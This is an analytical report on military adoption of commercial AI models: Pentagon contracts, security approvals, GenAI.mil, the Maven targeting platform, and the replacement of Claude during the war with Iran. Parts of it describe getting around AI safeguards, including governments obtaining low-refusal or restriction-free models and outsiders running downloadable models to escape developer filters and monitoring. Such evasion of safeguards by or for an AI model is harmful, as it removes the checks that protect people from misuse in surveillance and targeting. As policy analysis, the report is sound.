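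The signed page is weaker evidence than it looks, because two successive texts could both have had the number P00003. OpenAI's denial is also unusually specific. One signed document could prove it false, and the company knows that the Pentagon is legally required to release such documents. But OpenAI could have ended the argument by showing the contract, and it didn't. A later version, from 27 February, has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it. The Intercept's article carries no correction, but it discloses that the site is suing OpenAI over copyright.

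The draft explanation is somewhat more likely, though only the executed text would settle the question. Both sides' accounts support the narrower conclusion that the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse, which matters more for the speed of adaptation than which explanation is correct.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who has criticised military use of commercial models in her research, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few safeguards or none. That doesn't quite follow, because a model that seldom refuses can still run behind filters that block particular uses. OpenAI had said in February that it would supply no "guardrails off" models and would keep full discretion over its safeguards. A promise of rare refusals would have been in tension with that statement without strictly contradicting it.

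### Google and xAI

Other developers appear to have made more concessions. Albergotti, citing people briefed on the matter, reported that Google and Elon Musk's xAI had removed some model-level restrictions for the Pentagon, but did not specify which ones. OpenAI has also said that other laboratories reduced or removed their guardrails, but it did not name them and was defending its own contract by comparison with theirs.

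There is a little more evidence about Google. Its April 2026 agreement for classified work requires it to help adjust safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to a report by The Information that The Jerusalem Post carried. That report relied on one unnamed person, and Reuters could not verify it. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a source confirming the deal, but attributes the clause on safety settings to The Information. Fortune (2026) also reported that a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal complained publicly of a commitment to modify the filters. This makes the clause fairly credible, but it does not show that the government has asked for any adjustments.

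The contracts themselves cannot yet be compared. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment, and the released papers for Google and xAI have no such section. But The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the government had not yet handed over those companies' contracts for classified networks, where one would expect to find it.

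### Who loses time

Refusals have probably delayed the US government very little, because it can ask for a version of a model that refuses less. At least one developer had such a version in classified use before announcing it. ChatGPT was slow to reach GenAI.mil, but refusals were not the cause, since it arrived with its ordinary guardrails. Albergotti reported that OpenAI deliberated for months over whether its employees would accept the deployment. The Pentagon spent far more time on the dispute over what contracts may forbid than on refusals.

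Anthropic made Claude Gov exclusively for US customers, and a smaller ally's intelligence service that buys the commercial product may get the commercial refusals with it. The service would have to negotiate for exceptions with a much smaller budget than US agencies have.

Refusals cause contractors a moderate delay. A company building a tool for targeting support often starts with the public version of a model, and may find that the model refuses requests the tool was built to handle. Switching to a model with fewer refusals takes little programming, but the company then has to repeat its accuracy tests, and a customer's rules may exclude the model that refuses least, which in the EdgeRunner study was Chinese. A contractor that tunes a model before testing it for refusals can lose months, and could avoid most of this delay by testing before it chooses a model.

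An outsider, such as an armed group or a government that the developer won't supply, faces every safeguard on a hosted service and can't negotiate exceptions. Monitoring is a more serious obstacle there than refusals, because it can get the whole account suspended, while a refusal blocks only one answer. An outsider who runs a model on their own computer avoids the developer's filters and monitoring. DeepSeek R1, whose parameters anyone can download, answered two thirds of the veterans' questions without modification.

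## Contracts and security approval

Even when a model can answer an analyst's questions, the Pentagon has to buy it and a security official has to accept the risk of running it on a government network. With ChatGPT, about 14 months passed between OpenAI's first big Pentagon award and the day staff could log in to GenAI.mil, and signing the contracts took less time than the rest of the process.

### Buying a model as a prototype

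Most US defence purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard rulebook for federal contracts. The buying office usually publishes a request for proposals and then reviews the bids. The seller may need a cost accounting system that only the government asks for. A losing bidder can challenge the result in a federal court or before the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

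The Pentagon can avoid much of this with an "other transaction agreement". These agreements are exempt from many procurement laws, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials can skip the formal request and choose a supplier based on short written papers or presentations. Rivals have fewer ways to delay the award because GAO generally cannot review it. Negotiators write their own terms, starting from what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper".

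Most of the money spent this way goes to prototypes. Legally, a new military use of a commercial product can count as a prototype. This suits foundation models, because they already exist and the Pentagon wants to find out whether they work for soldiers and analysts. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, it can place a larger order with the same company without a new competition, according to the *Contracting Cone*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's school for procurement staff.

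How much time these agreements save is unclear. The Congressional Research Service lists faster awards as a potential benefit but gives no figure. Spending through them grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, yet GAO found that the Pentagon did not know how many prototypes had led to production. For ten of 18 weapon systems that GAO examined, officials planned to return to standard contracts for production, which they said gave them a better view of costs.

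Signing a contract quickly also doesn't ensure that the product will work. The Army used one of these agreements, worth up to $21.9 billion, to order augmented-reality headsets from Microsoft. Hardware and software faults delayed the programme, the Army scaled it back, and by 2025 it was planning to look for a new design.

The Pentagon nevertheless issued a directive in March 2025 that made such agreements the default for its software purchasing route, according to MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026).

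### The 2025 awards and what the contracts contain

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI had received its award a month earlier.

The ceiling is a poor guide to actual spending. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, or 1 percent of the maximum. The contract database HigherGov still lists a value of $1,999,999 after an amendment that moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027. That record may omit other orders, so OpenAI may have earned more.

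The contract documents that The Intercept obtained describe a closer relationship than a software sale. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets for military uses and brief them on missions, threats and its plans for AI. In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and what they expect to build next. Their engineers and policy staff also take part in tabletop exercises, which are discussion-based war games.

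The test data could save the most time. Before release, a developer could use realistic test sets to find weaknesses that public image tests miss, such as trouble with decoys or rare radars. The papers allow the Pentagon to share this data but don't show how much it has shared.

Sharing test data also has a drawback, because a developer can tune a model to a test it has seen. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), by a US Navy engineering officer, points out that a Pentagon testing manual therefore requires test data that is independent of the contractor's training data. To meet this requirement, the Pentagon would have to withhold a second set of images or reports from the contractor.

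Under an amendment of 27 February 2026 covering its work on classified networks, OpenAI will place engineers inside the military to help people install and use its system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. Engineers on site can fix a bad instruction or a broken connection the same day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed", so contract talks can evidently move fast when both sides want an agreement.

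Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, objected to engineers working "in lockstep" with the military on surveillance and targeting. Khlaaf called another clause a conflict of interest because it has the companies forecast the risks of their own products. Officials who accept the seller's account of the risks can approve a model sooner, but they will know less about the model.

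### Preparing and testing the network

Security approval depends first on how sensitive the data is. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* explains that impact level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, and that GenAI.mil's new models are cleared for it. Level 6 covers Secret data. Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). An analyst whose reports are Secret therefore cannot use a model approved only for level 5 to work on them.

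Next, engineers set up the model in a government cloud that keeps its data separate from the commercial service. OpenAI says it does not use this data to train its public models (Breaking Defense, 2026). Pentagon security staff were initially very worried because commercial AI services stored what users typed.

Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a former defence official who called this preparation "arduous". The team has to find enough computing power, keep track of the users and their security conditions, gather the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could get out.

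Someone also has to check that the model does its job. According to Courtney, the testing manual has three stages: testing the model alone, the model connected to the rest of the system, and the whole system in operation. A language model might summarise reports well in the first stage but fail in the second because the connecting software cuts off long documents.

The authorization to operate comes last. Courtney says getting it takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. He gives no data for that range, but what happened with ChatGPT fits it.

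### What has to be repeated

An authorization covers a system in a particular setting. If the Army approves an AI tool for a headquarters network, soldiers still can't use it on a disconnected computer in the field until officials have assessed that setting separately. Moving a tool to another military service can be harder. In Courtney's example, the Air Force has certified software that predicts aircraft engine faults, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines, but the Navy's testers aren't even required to read the Air Force's evidence.

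The military services disagree about what test evidence is sufficient. Each decides for itself how many samples a test needs, which statistical methods are valid, and which attacks a system must withstand. Congress has ordered a common framework for assessing models, but it is not due until June 2027.

Changing the model inside an approved system should be easier. Courtney recommends authorizing the platform instead of each model, and sees GenAI.mil as the place to do it. Officials would approve the cloud and its access controls once, and developers could then replace the model without restarting the approval process. The new model would still need tests for accuracy and resistance to attack, but a unit that has kept a good set of test images or reports could run the accuracy tests in days.

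He also proposes setting deadlines by risk. A chatbot for office work would get an automated check within 72 hours. Intelligence analysis aids that one service had already certified would get a 15-day review by the next service. Targeting software would go through the full process.

Fifteen days is probably enough for a tool that summarises reports, since Army and Navy reports are both ordinary text with some jargon. It is harder to defend for image models, because a false-alarm rate measured over desert doesn't apply to a harbour. The Navy would need its own test images ready before the 15 days began. Courtney himself expects the services to resist, and doubts that Navy testers would accept a joint board's ruling that an Army-certified model is good enough at sea.

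### The 30-day target

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memo of 9 January 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the military could not work with models that were "months or years old". He told the CDAO to arrange with developers that the newest models could reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for future model purchases. He also asked for contracts that permit "any lawful use", the demand at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

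To speed up approvals, the memo creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. It also calls for parts of the Pentagon to accept each other's existing authorizations faster. Officials who refuse the CDAO's requests for data have seven days to justify the refusal.

The board is poorly suited to a 30-day deadline because a problem that comes up the day after a meeting could wait almost the whole period unless members act before the next one. Courtney objects that the board deals with each obstacle only after it appears, and argues that the services need a standing process for accepting one another's models. The board also can't waive the AI security rules that Congress wrote into the defence act of December 2025.

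The target could change which companies win contracts. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, predicts that the Pentagon will give weight to how quickly a supplier can update its product. It adds that security standards will probably stay strict and that some companies may need a separate product for the Pentagon. A large developer can maintain two versions of a model more easily than a start-up.

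Hegseth argues that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Some evidence supports this. In the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026), a Pentagon official said that an Army corps had used GenAI.mil to write a set of operations orders in about six weeks instead of the usual nine to twelve months. This is one anecdote from an interested party, but if it is even half true, going months without any model wastes a lot of time.

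This is a much weaker argument for having the newest model. A staff officer who summarises policy documents gains a lot from getting a first language model but little from replacing a March model with a July one. The gain is larger for image work, where newer models have quickly become better at locating objects, but the unit also has more to retest. The Pentagon would probably save its staff more time by speeding up first approvals than by trying to keep up with each new version.

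### ChatGPT's route to GenAI.mil

ChatGPT is the best-documented test of the target so far.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI receives its prototype award |
| 9 December 2025 | GenAI.mil opens with Google's Gemini |
| 9 February 2026 | OpenAI announces that ChatGPT will join |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 to the public |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.4 reaches Amazon's government cloud |
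| 16 June 2026 | News reports give OpenAI's forecast of an "early July" debut |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI makes GPT-5.6 generally available |
| 31 August 2026 | ChatGPT opens to Pentagon staff |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Astra |

Staff waited 203 days after OpenAI's announcement for ChatGPT to launch on GenAI.mil. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) gave a date about eight weeks before the actual launch. Nextgov/FCW attributes the wait to months of security testing but doesn't explain why the launch missed the July date.

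The 30-day target counts from a model's public release, so the delay depends on which version staff received. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that staff had "5.4 Terra" at launch and would get GPT-5.6 Terra "soon". The source most likely meant GPT-5.4, because OpenAI introduced the Terra tier only with GPT-5.6, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna* (Polinder, 2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work* (Nolan, 2026) reported GPT-5.4's release on 5 March. If so, the model was 179 days old when staff got it, about six times the target. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public (OpenAI, 2026).

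The 179 days are a slightly unfair measure of how fast updates will be, since they include building an environment that OpenAI can reuse. GPT-5.6 is a better guide. It had been generally available for 53 days when ChatGPT opened on the portal without it, so the Pentagon had already missed its 30-day target by 23 days. But that update also had to wait for the first launch. New versions of Gemini would be a cleaner test, because Google's environment has been running since December 2025.

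The dates also suggest that the model itself did not cause the delay. Work on the Pentagon's version began in February, before GPT-5.4 was public, so OpenAI must have started with an older model or with the surrounding environment. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform* reports that GPT-5.4 was available to federal users on Amazon's government cloud in June. GPT-5.4 took about three months to reach that cloud and almost three more to reach GenAI.mil.

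The timing for Grok, xAI's model, supports the same conclusion. In about December 2025, two months before the ChatGPT announcement, the Pentagon signed an agreement to add Grok, yet both opened on 31 August. The two companies may have been waiting for the same people, or officials may simply have preferred a joint launch.

Google took about five months to get from its award to the opening of GenAI.mil, compared with more than 13 for xAI and 14 for OpenAI. Google supplied an existing government version of Gemini, which may have spared it some of the work. Claude was also supposed to be added to the platform, but the contract dispute ended that plan.

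Staff did not get every feature available to the public. The Department of War's launch announcement lists chat, files, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT for particular tasks, with further features to follow. It doesn't mention a programming interface, which lets other software send requests to a model. Staff don't need one to fill in travel forms, but it would save a lot of time for a unit with 10,000 reports to sort. If an analyst needs 30 seconds to paste each report into a chat window and copy out the answer, the job takes 83 hours, while a short program could do it overnight.

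### Agreements for classified networks

Most intelligence analysts need a model at level 6 or above. Until early 2026, Claude was the only model allowed on the Pentagon's classified network, according to the Washington Examiner. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* states that all eight will provide resources for levels 6 and 7.

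Such an agreement is an early step. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies had contracts and others were still settling the details. The announcements gave no prices and no date for analysts to start using the models. Not all eight agreements added a new model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a letter to Hegseth that Reflection, a start-up backed by NVIDIA, had not yet released a model to the public.

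Warren (2026) asked for the contract texts and for the Pentagon's method of comparing the accuracy of different models on a given task. The second request is more useful for judging whether the approvals are too fast. The May announcement cited user numbers and a claim that staff had cut many tasks from months to days as evidence of success. Both came from the unclassified portal, and the announcement gave no error rates. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, welcomed the agreements as "long overdue". She and Warren could both be right, since the Pentagon can buy models late and still test them too little.

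Judging by the wait for ChatGPT, seven months is a reasonable guess for a classified version if the company has to build a new environment and put it through the same kind of tests. Stricter rules could make it longer. A company whose classified environment is already running could be much quicker. Having several approved suppliers should also help the next time one drops out, because the Pentagon would not have to start with a new contract.

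### Buying what another force already uses

NATO reportedly took six months to buy the Maven Smart System, a finished product that US forces already used. ChatGPT took about as long, seven months, to go from announcement to launch, but that figure measures something different, because those months came after OpenAI had its prototype agreement and went largely into preparing and securing the service.

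Allies can save time by choosing a product that another military has already tried, because they can ask its users what goes wrong. They can't simply copy the approval, because a US authorization applies to US networks. Even the US Navy can ignore the Air Force's test results, and a foreign defence ministry has less reason to rely on them. A small ally also has to prepare its own secure cloud for far fewer users, which raises the cost per analyst and makes the ally less attractive to a developer with larger customers waiting.

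## Connecting models to intelligence and targeting software

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official with access to GenAI.mil, where ChatGPT and Grok had become available less than two weeks earlier. The official said that a private Claude subscription at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil had no programming interface and did not work inside an email inbox. The official also couldn't build agents, programs that let a model carry out a series of steps by itself. The time comparison is one anonymous person's estimate, and the complaint about agents can't have applied to everyone, because the portal's staff had taught sailors in Hawaii to build them in July. Still, the official was complaining about missing connections, which a better model would not have supplied.

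Intelligence analysts need even more connections. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the lorries in this morning's satellite image of a port are the ones that a drone filmed on Tuesday. A model in a chat window has neither the image nor the video, so the analyst has to find and upload both. Connected software would fetch them from live feeds and check that the analyst is allowed to see them. It would put both sightings on a map and link each to the original frame, so that someone could check the answer. It would also send the result to whoever has to act on it, so that the analyst wouldn't have to retype everything into another program.

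### What the Maven Smart System contains

The US military mostly gets these connections from the Maven Smart System. In *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, Vincent (2026) quotes a Marine Corps message that describes Maven as a commercial software platform that the government owns and the contractor Palantir operates. The Pentagon owns the data and interfaces. The system takes in drone video, satellite images, troop records and supply data. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* also lists radar and radio signals, and puts the number of sensor types at more than 150.

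Several kinds of software then work on this material.

| Part | What it does | Kind of software |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Marks people, vehicles and equipment in images and video, and records where they are | Computer-vision models |
| Text functions | Summarise and sort written information | Language models, including Claude until 2026 |
| Weapon matching | Suggests a weapon for each target | A recommendation tool of unpublished design |
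| Map and workflow | Shows forces and targets, and passes requests between people | Mostly conventional software |

From 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's digital and AI office, the CDAO, paid for the licences and managed the text functions, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. A March 2026 memo moved oversight of the whole Maven system to the CDAO, which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, as Newsroom America reported. The old division suggests, but doesn't prove, that Claude worked mainly on text after other models had searched the images. Claude can also read images, and the Pentagon has not published a diagram showing which model handles what.

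*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study, gives the best public account of how people use Maven. Users choose which detection algorithms to run, and the software highlights images that may show a target. An intelligence analyst then reviews those images. If the analyst's unit wants to strike, Maven sends the request to the decision-makers, and the chain of command must approve it before a firing unit gets the task. After a strike, analysts assess the damage and record their findings in Maven.

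Each user sees a map of friendly forces and targets, filtered by the user's job and security clearance. This allowed NATO members to join one of the exercises in 2023 without seeing everything the Americans saw.

The public descriptions include human review of the detection and human approval of the strike, but they don't establish how carefully people do either. An approver can complete the approval step in the software by clicking through a list, without opening the original video.

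### Twenty people and two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, with a targeting cell of roughly 20 people. According to a much-repeated estimate from Probasco's study, this cell matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history.

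The estimate is based on interviews that the research team conducted between June 2023 and February 2024 with current and former members of the corps, officials in the Pentagon's intelligence office, and contractors who worked on Maven. Most interviewees had built, used or paid for the system. The team also attended one development exercise. The study doesn't define "performance" or report how many targets each cell handled per hour or the number of mistakes.

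The comparison is also between a war and a set of exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. It is unclear what jobs the 2,000 did. If some of them collected intelligence or kept the computers running, the 20 probably relied on other people for that work, including Palantir's engineers, who sat beside the soldiers. A large saving is plausible, because without Maven people had to request data, match munitions and obtain permission by hand, but a hundredfold cut in total labour is much less plausible.

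Language models can't account for the estimated staffing benefit, because Probasco describes computer vision and workflow tools, and the interviews ended before Claude reached classified networks. If the estimate is even roughly right, most of the benefit came from connecting data and people.

Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If all 20 people in the cell did nothing but decide, each would have 72 seconds per target. Sandboxx says Maven can already nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour, but nominating targets is very different from deciding on them. A program can list 1,000 places in seconds, but someone still has to find out what is at each one.

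### Users

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official quoted by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Mazol linked the growth to the war with Iran. Far more people, 1.7 million, had used GenAI.mil by August, but Maven holds operational data, so its users are much more likely to be doing intelligence or targeting work. Mazol did not define a user, and his count could include people who log in once a month.

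Access is still spreading. From 1 October, the Marine Corps let authorised staff at every level of covered units have their own accounts. A person familiar with the plan told Vincent that this would include accounts on Secret and Top Secret networks. The Pentagon had already raised the ceiling of Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

One attraction of Maven is that users have fewer programs to learn. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. The U.S. Army is adding Maven to its officer courses so that graduates can use the software their next unit already has. The platform is therefore harder to replace than any model inside it, because changing the model requires new instructions, while changing the platform would require retraining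 100,000 people.

### Language models in the war with Iran

Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that Claude was the first of the leading commercial models to run on classified US networks, through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude was "deeply integrated" into Maven by February 2026. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to ban Claude's developer, Anthropic, from Pentagon work. The United States and Israel began striking Iran the next day.

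Officials have openly confirmed that AI played a part in US operations against Iran. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said its forces used AI tools to manage large amounts of data. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials also said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

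The evidence for Claude's role comes mostly from unnamed people. Five of them described the US and Israeli use of Maven, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude partly powers the US version. According to The Decoder, The Washington Post reported that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The strongest claim came from The Wall Street Journal, which reported that Central Command had used Claude for purposes including "target identification", according to The Intercept.

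These reports together make it very likely that Claude helped with targeting in Iran, but they don't establish that Claude picked the targets. The Washington Post attributed the suggestions and coordinates to Maven as a whole, and the coordinates could have come from a detector or an older database. Defense One objected to descriptions of a Claude-based system at Central Command because Claude was one part of a larger platform. "Target identification" could mean that Claude proposed a building as a target, or that it summarised ten reports about a building an analyst had already chosen. Even the second use would matter, because an error in the summary could mislead the analyst.

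The strike counts are also poor evidence of how fast AI can find new targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Central Command reported 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours, but planners had probably prepared many of those targets long before the war. If Maven really can nominate 1,000 targets an hour, it could have listed all 13,000 in 13 hours, so the pace of the campaign must have depended mainly on aircraft, munitions and the time people spent on checking and planning.

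The Pentagon has not published how many of the 13,000 targets involved a language model, how many suggestions people rejected, or how long they spent on each one. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in the strike on a girls' school on the first day of the war.

### Replacing Claude

Hegseth's ban forced the Pentagon to replace one model with others in software that was in wartime use. Officials gave dates along the way, which provide an unusual measure of how long such a replacement takes.

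| Date in 2026 | Days since the break | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| About 2 March | 3 | The Pentagon starts testing other models |
| 17 March | 18 | Stanley says that it will take more than a month to start the transition |
| 1 May | 63 | The Pentagon announces agreements with other companies for classified networks |
| 25 May | 87 | Bloomberg still describes Maven as relying heavily on Claude |
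| 10 September | 195 | Emil Michael, the technology chief, says Maven moved "months ago" and about 90 percent of all classified work has moved |
| 30 September | 215 | Michael's target for the rest |

Nobody has given the exact day Maven stopped using Claude, but the table narrows it down. If Bloomberg's description was up to date, the switch was completed after 25 May. If "months ago" means at least two, it was completed by about 10 July. Maven's move probably took three to four and a half months from the break. Both limits are uncertain, because news reports often repeat old background and Michael was speaking loosely.

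The other classified systems took longer. The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Anthropic's products, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). When that period ended in late August, about a tenth of the work still had to move. Michael forecast that it would be finished by the end of September. Vincent's report on the court case, three weeks after that date, describes the two sides as still at an impasse and doesn't mention whether the migration was complete. The last tenth may well have included the systems that were hardest to move, so it may not have moved on time.

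#### What Palantir had to rebuild

Palantir had built prompts and workflows in Maven with Claude, and it had to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software, according to The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). A prompt here is a standing instruction that the software sends with each request. A workflow links several requests, using the answer to one as the input to the next.

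Small differences between models can break such a chain. Suppose a prompt asks for the number of vehicles in a patrol report, and the next program expects a numeral. The old model wrote "12" and the new one writes "about a dozen". A person would hardly notice, but the program may reject the answer or leave the vehicles off the map. Someone has to find these faults one by one and adjust the prompt or the program that reads the answer.

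In the Pentagon's own tests, the models responded differently to the same prompts, and testers got better results when they used different prompts for different models. A quick trial with the old prompts would therefore not have been a fair test of the replacements.

Programming accounted for only part of the delay. According to Scientific American, engineers must remove each integration piece by piece, and a replacement needs security approval before it can be used on a classified system. Experienced operators also learn how a particular model goes wrong, and much of that knowledge loses its value when the model changes. An analyst who knew which of Claude's summaries to double-check has to learn this again for ChatGPT.

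Palantir could keep Maven's sensor feeds, map, user permissions and approval steps because they did not depend on Claude. As far as public documents show, the object detectors did not depend on it either. This is probably why Palantir could replace the language model during a war without taking Maven out of service.

#### What users thought of the replacements

Michael said that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. This is weak evidence, because Michael was defending the decision to drop Claude. The users were also probably comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with an older Claude, since Anthropic's later models were unlikely to be added to Maven after the ban. The remark about Grok's speed is more useful, because someone who has to sort thousands of short messages may reasonably prefer a fast model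 to a slightly better one.

In a small formal test, the Pentagon asked 25 heavy users of AI from five regional commands to try models from OpenAI, Google and others, to find out which best support military operations. A senior official told Bloomberg that some users had expected to prefer Claude but that there was less resistance than the Pentagon had feared. The official gave no scores or rankings. The tests ran on a platform separate from Maven, so they would have missed faults that appear only when a model receives live data and passes its answers to other programs.

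Even if all 25 users agreed, their verdict would not show how often each model is wrong, which matters most for intelligence work. People tend to like quick, fluent answers, and a false summary can be quick and fluent. A better test would give the old and new models the same few hundred reports inside Maven and compare their output with answers that analysts had already checked. The Pentagon may have run such a test in secret, and it has said it might publish its final evaluation.

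### How long the surrounding software took

A few months for a new model looks quick compared with the history of Maven. According to the U.S. Department of War, Scarlet Dragon began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters. Other military services connected their own tools in October 2021, and the Space Force joined in February 2023. By the start of the war with Iran, the software had been through about six years of these exercises, and almost nine years had passed since the memo that created Project Maven.

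The developers worked in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise that tested the latest changes. About 24 such cycles fit in six years. Replacing Claude in Maven took roughly as long as one to one and a half cycles.

Most of the cycles went into things that a model's developer can't supply. At least 21 companies took part, and interviews suggested that as many as 70 might have. The Pentagon sometimes had two companies build the same part, such as the user interface, and compared the results. When changing weather made a detection algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. At times they switched algorithms off. Early on, one soldier said, with an expletive, that the technology didn't work. Some companies started before they had a contract or worked at a loss, which many start-ups couldn't afford.

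Maven began as a way to analyse drone video, but its leaders shifted money and attention towards artillery, which disrupted the intelligence community's plans for the funds. The resulting software connects intelligence to strikes very well, which helps explain why a language model in Maven is so close to targeting even if its only task is to summarise.

Not every military needs six years, because much of that time went into discovering what users wanted, and later buyers get a product that already reflects those findings. But a force that wants to keep its own map and databases has to build the links itself. A better language model will shorten only part of that work, such as writing the connecting code, because database owners still have to agree to give access.

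The Pentagon now wants several models in its classified systems at once. Michael said that depending on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of one's view of the dispute with Anthropic. If two or three approved models are already connected, and someone has kept each model's prompts up to date and measured its errors, switching models for a simple task could take only days.

This needs more secure computing capacity, which is in short supply. Mazol said on 22 September that secure computing was one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because it can't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund its own data centres and smaller units in containers for troops in the field. Until it has them, analysts on classified networks may have to wait to use the models nominally available to them.

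## Usage policies and attempts to enforce them

A usage policy, the developer's written rules on what customers may do with its models, can slow a military user by forbidding a use, by giving the developer a standard for catching breaches, or by giving it grounds to withdraw the service. In the cases documented so far, none of these delayed intelligence work for long. The best-documented delay came when the Pentagon removed Claude from its classified systems after Anthropic refused to delete two restrictions from its policy.

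### The bans that developers dropped

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy forbade "military and warfare" uses, citing a high risk of physical harm. On 10 January OpenAI published a new policy without those words, as The Intercept reported two days later. The new policy forbade users to "develop or use weapons" or injure others. A spokesperson said that surveillance of communications was still forbidden but that some national security uses fitted the company's mission. Taken literally, the old policy barred all military uses, including payroll. Under the new one, an analyst could use the model to summarise patrol reports, but probably not to help pick a missile target. A later version, from October 2025, required OpenAI's approval for national security and intelligence uses.

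Anthropic kept its general policy and wrote exceptions for selected government customers. In June 2024 it announced that they could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", such as spotting covert influence campaigns or warning of possible military action. Its bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations still applied to them. The terms for the Pentagon later became much looser. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that by January 2026 the terms permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

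In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google pledged not to build weapons, or technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It deleted both pledges on 4 February 2025. In the principles that replaced them, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not explicitly rule out any military use.

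| Rules | Intelligence analysis | Surveillance | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, until January 2024 | No military use | No military use | No military use |
| OpenAI, from January 2024 | Allowed | Not of communications | No use of weapons |
| Anthropic's exceptions, June 2024 | Foreign intelligence only | No exception announced | No use of weapons |
| Anthropic's Pentagon terms, January 2026 | Foreign intelligence allowed | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare |
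| Google, 2018 to February 2025 | Allowed | Not against international norms | No technology mainly meant to injure |
| Google, since February 2025 | Allowed | No specific ban | No specific ban |
| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, March 2026 | Allowed, but not for the Pentagon's intelligence agencies | No deliberate surveillance of Americans | A person decides where law or Pentagon policy requires it |

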